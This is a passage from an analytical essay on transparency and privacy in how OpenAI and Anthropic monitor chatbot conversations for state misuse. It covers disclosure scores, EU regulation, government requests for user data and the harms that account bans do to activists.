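Companies have little reason to volunteer such figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40. Part of that fall reflects new scoring criteria and the inclusion of other companies, but OpenAI's score dropped by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5. Both were in a middle group that averaged 36. One of the subjects companies disclosed least about was how people use the models after release and with what effect, which includes state misuse. The index measures what companies make public, so a high score would not prove that a company's disclosures were accurate.

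The most relevant law is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online services to report regularly on how they moderate content. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish these reports. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the law covers only some features of Claude.ai, and the official templates don't always suit it. The law was written mainly for services such as social networks, where moderators remove posts that other people can see. A police officer who asks a chatbot for a dossier publishes nothing, so the amount of content removed is a poor measure of how well a company stops this kind of misuse.

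ChatGPT may face stricter EU rules. Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026) reported in April that the European Commission was assessing whether to treat it as a very large search engine, because its user numbers exceeded the threshold of 45 million. That designation would require independent audits and access to some data for approved researchers. An audit could check whether OpenAI describes its enforcement accurately, but the law does not specifically require auditors to reinvestigate a threat report.

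Wan and colleagues also mention the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which deal mainly with how developers assess their models and handle serious safety risks. Neither law requires a company to publish how many dissidents its users profiled or how many of those dissidents it warned.

### The privacy objection

More disclosure would not address objections to the monitoring itself. The companies scan everyone's conversations with software to find a few state operators. Anthropic uses specialised versions of Claude to look for violations in real time. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human review.

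People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, failing marriages and trouble with the law. Some write things they have told nobody else. Months of questions can show what a person believes, fears and plans to do, even if a single question may reveal little. Account-level monitoring works by finding such patterns. A user who knows this may stop asking about a protest or a sexual health problem, and statistics on bans would not include that loss.

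The burden also falls heavily on the people monitoring should protect. A journalist working through leaked police files, a rights group documenting arrests or an exile translating threats against her family may upload the same material as a security bureau, so a detector that flags the bureau will tend to flag them too. Even when a review correctly clears the user and no ban follows, an employee may have had to read the names of confidential sources to reach that conclusion.

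Deleting conversations quickly would reduce that risk, but investigators would lose the pattern they are looking for. A company cannot keep records only for guilty users, because it does not yet know which users those are.

Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI disclosed enough about how long it keeps data and when it deletes it to meet the index's standard, but Anthropic did not. This was one of only two criteria that OpenAI met and Anthropic did not. The gap matters more because Anthropic puts so much emphasis on detecting long-running misuse, and users can't judge how much privacy they give up to monitoring if they don't know how long the company keeps their records.

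### Government demands for chatbot records

Once a company stores conversations, governments can ask for them. OpenAI received 13 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2024 and 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic reported no government requests of any kind for the first half of 2025 and two requests for content in the following six months.

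| Period | Company | Account details only | Content | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | OpenAI | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| January–June 2025 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2025 | OpenAI | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| July–December 2025 | Anthropic | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| January–June 2026 | OpenAI | 620 | 146 | 28 |

These numbers are small for services with so many users, and investigators of serious crimes have good reasons to seek such records. But requests to OpenAI for content grew elevenfold in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 such requests, affecting 84 accounts.

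The published figures also have gaps. Anthropic publishes its count of American national security demands a year late and in broad bands. For 2024 it gave the number as "0-99", so readers can't tell whether it received any. American agencies can also ask a company to preserve an account's data, for example for 90 days, while they get legal authority to see it. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts.

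Private parties can also seek records. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published instructions for lawyers who want user data in civil cases. A state-linked company that sued an exile in an American court might try to get the exile's chatbot history this way. OpenAI says that, where legally possible and appropriate, it notifies users before it discloses anything, so the exile would often have a chance to object.

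### How the companies answer

Both companies say they resist improper demands. OpenAI's policy is to give governments user data only under valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or physical safety. Anthropic says it challenges overly broad requests and tells affected users about requests unless it believes the law forbids telling them or the situation is an emergency. The figures give these promises some support. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in one of ten emergency requests, and Anthropic provided account details in seven of twenty cases.

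But those figures cover only what governments ask for, not the intelligence Anthropic chooses to share with authorities after a ban. Anthropic does not say in its threat reports whether that intelligence includes users' names or parts of their conversations. If investigators have misidentified someone, being reported to authorities could harm that person more than losing the account, because an appeal to Anthropic cannot remove a file from a police database.

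Anthropic also tries to protect users' privacy with analysis tools such as Clio. Clio's summaries protect privacy better than having employees browse through chats, especially when the question is about general trends. They protect a suspect much less, because investigators must return to an identifiable account before they can ban it. The original conversations also still exist, so a court can demand them.

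These measures reduce users' loss of privacy but do not eliminate it. Some monitoring is still justified, because the people in a security bureau's dossiers never agreed to Anthropic's terms and cannot opt out by closing an account. Their safety can outweigh a user's interest in keeping software from examining the account. It does not justify keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely or letting employees read them out of curiosity. A company that wants users to accept monitoring should at least publish how long it keeps their data and how often human reviewers read the conversations of users who are then cleared.

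Users can appeal a ban, but some bans that follow the rules still do harm. An Iranian activist who reaches Claude through a VPN breaks the same regional restriction as the paramilitary units that used the "Arman" system. If Anthropic closes the activist's account, an appeal will probably fail, and the company will not count the ban as a mistake.
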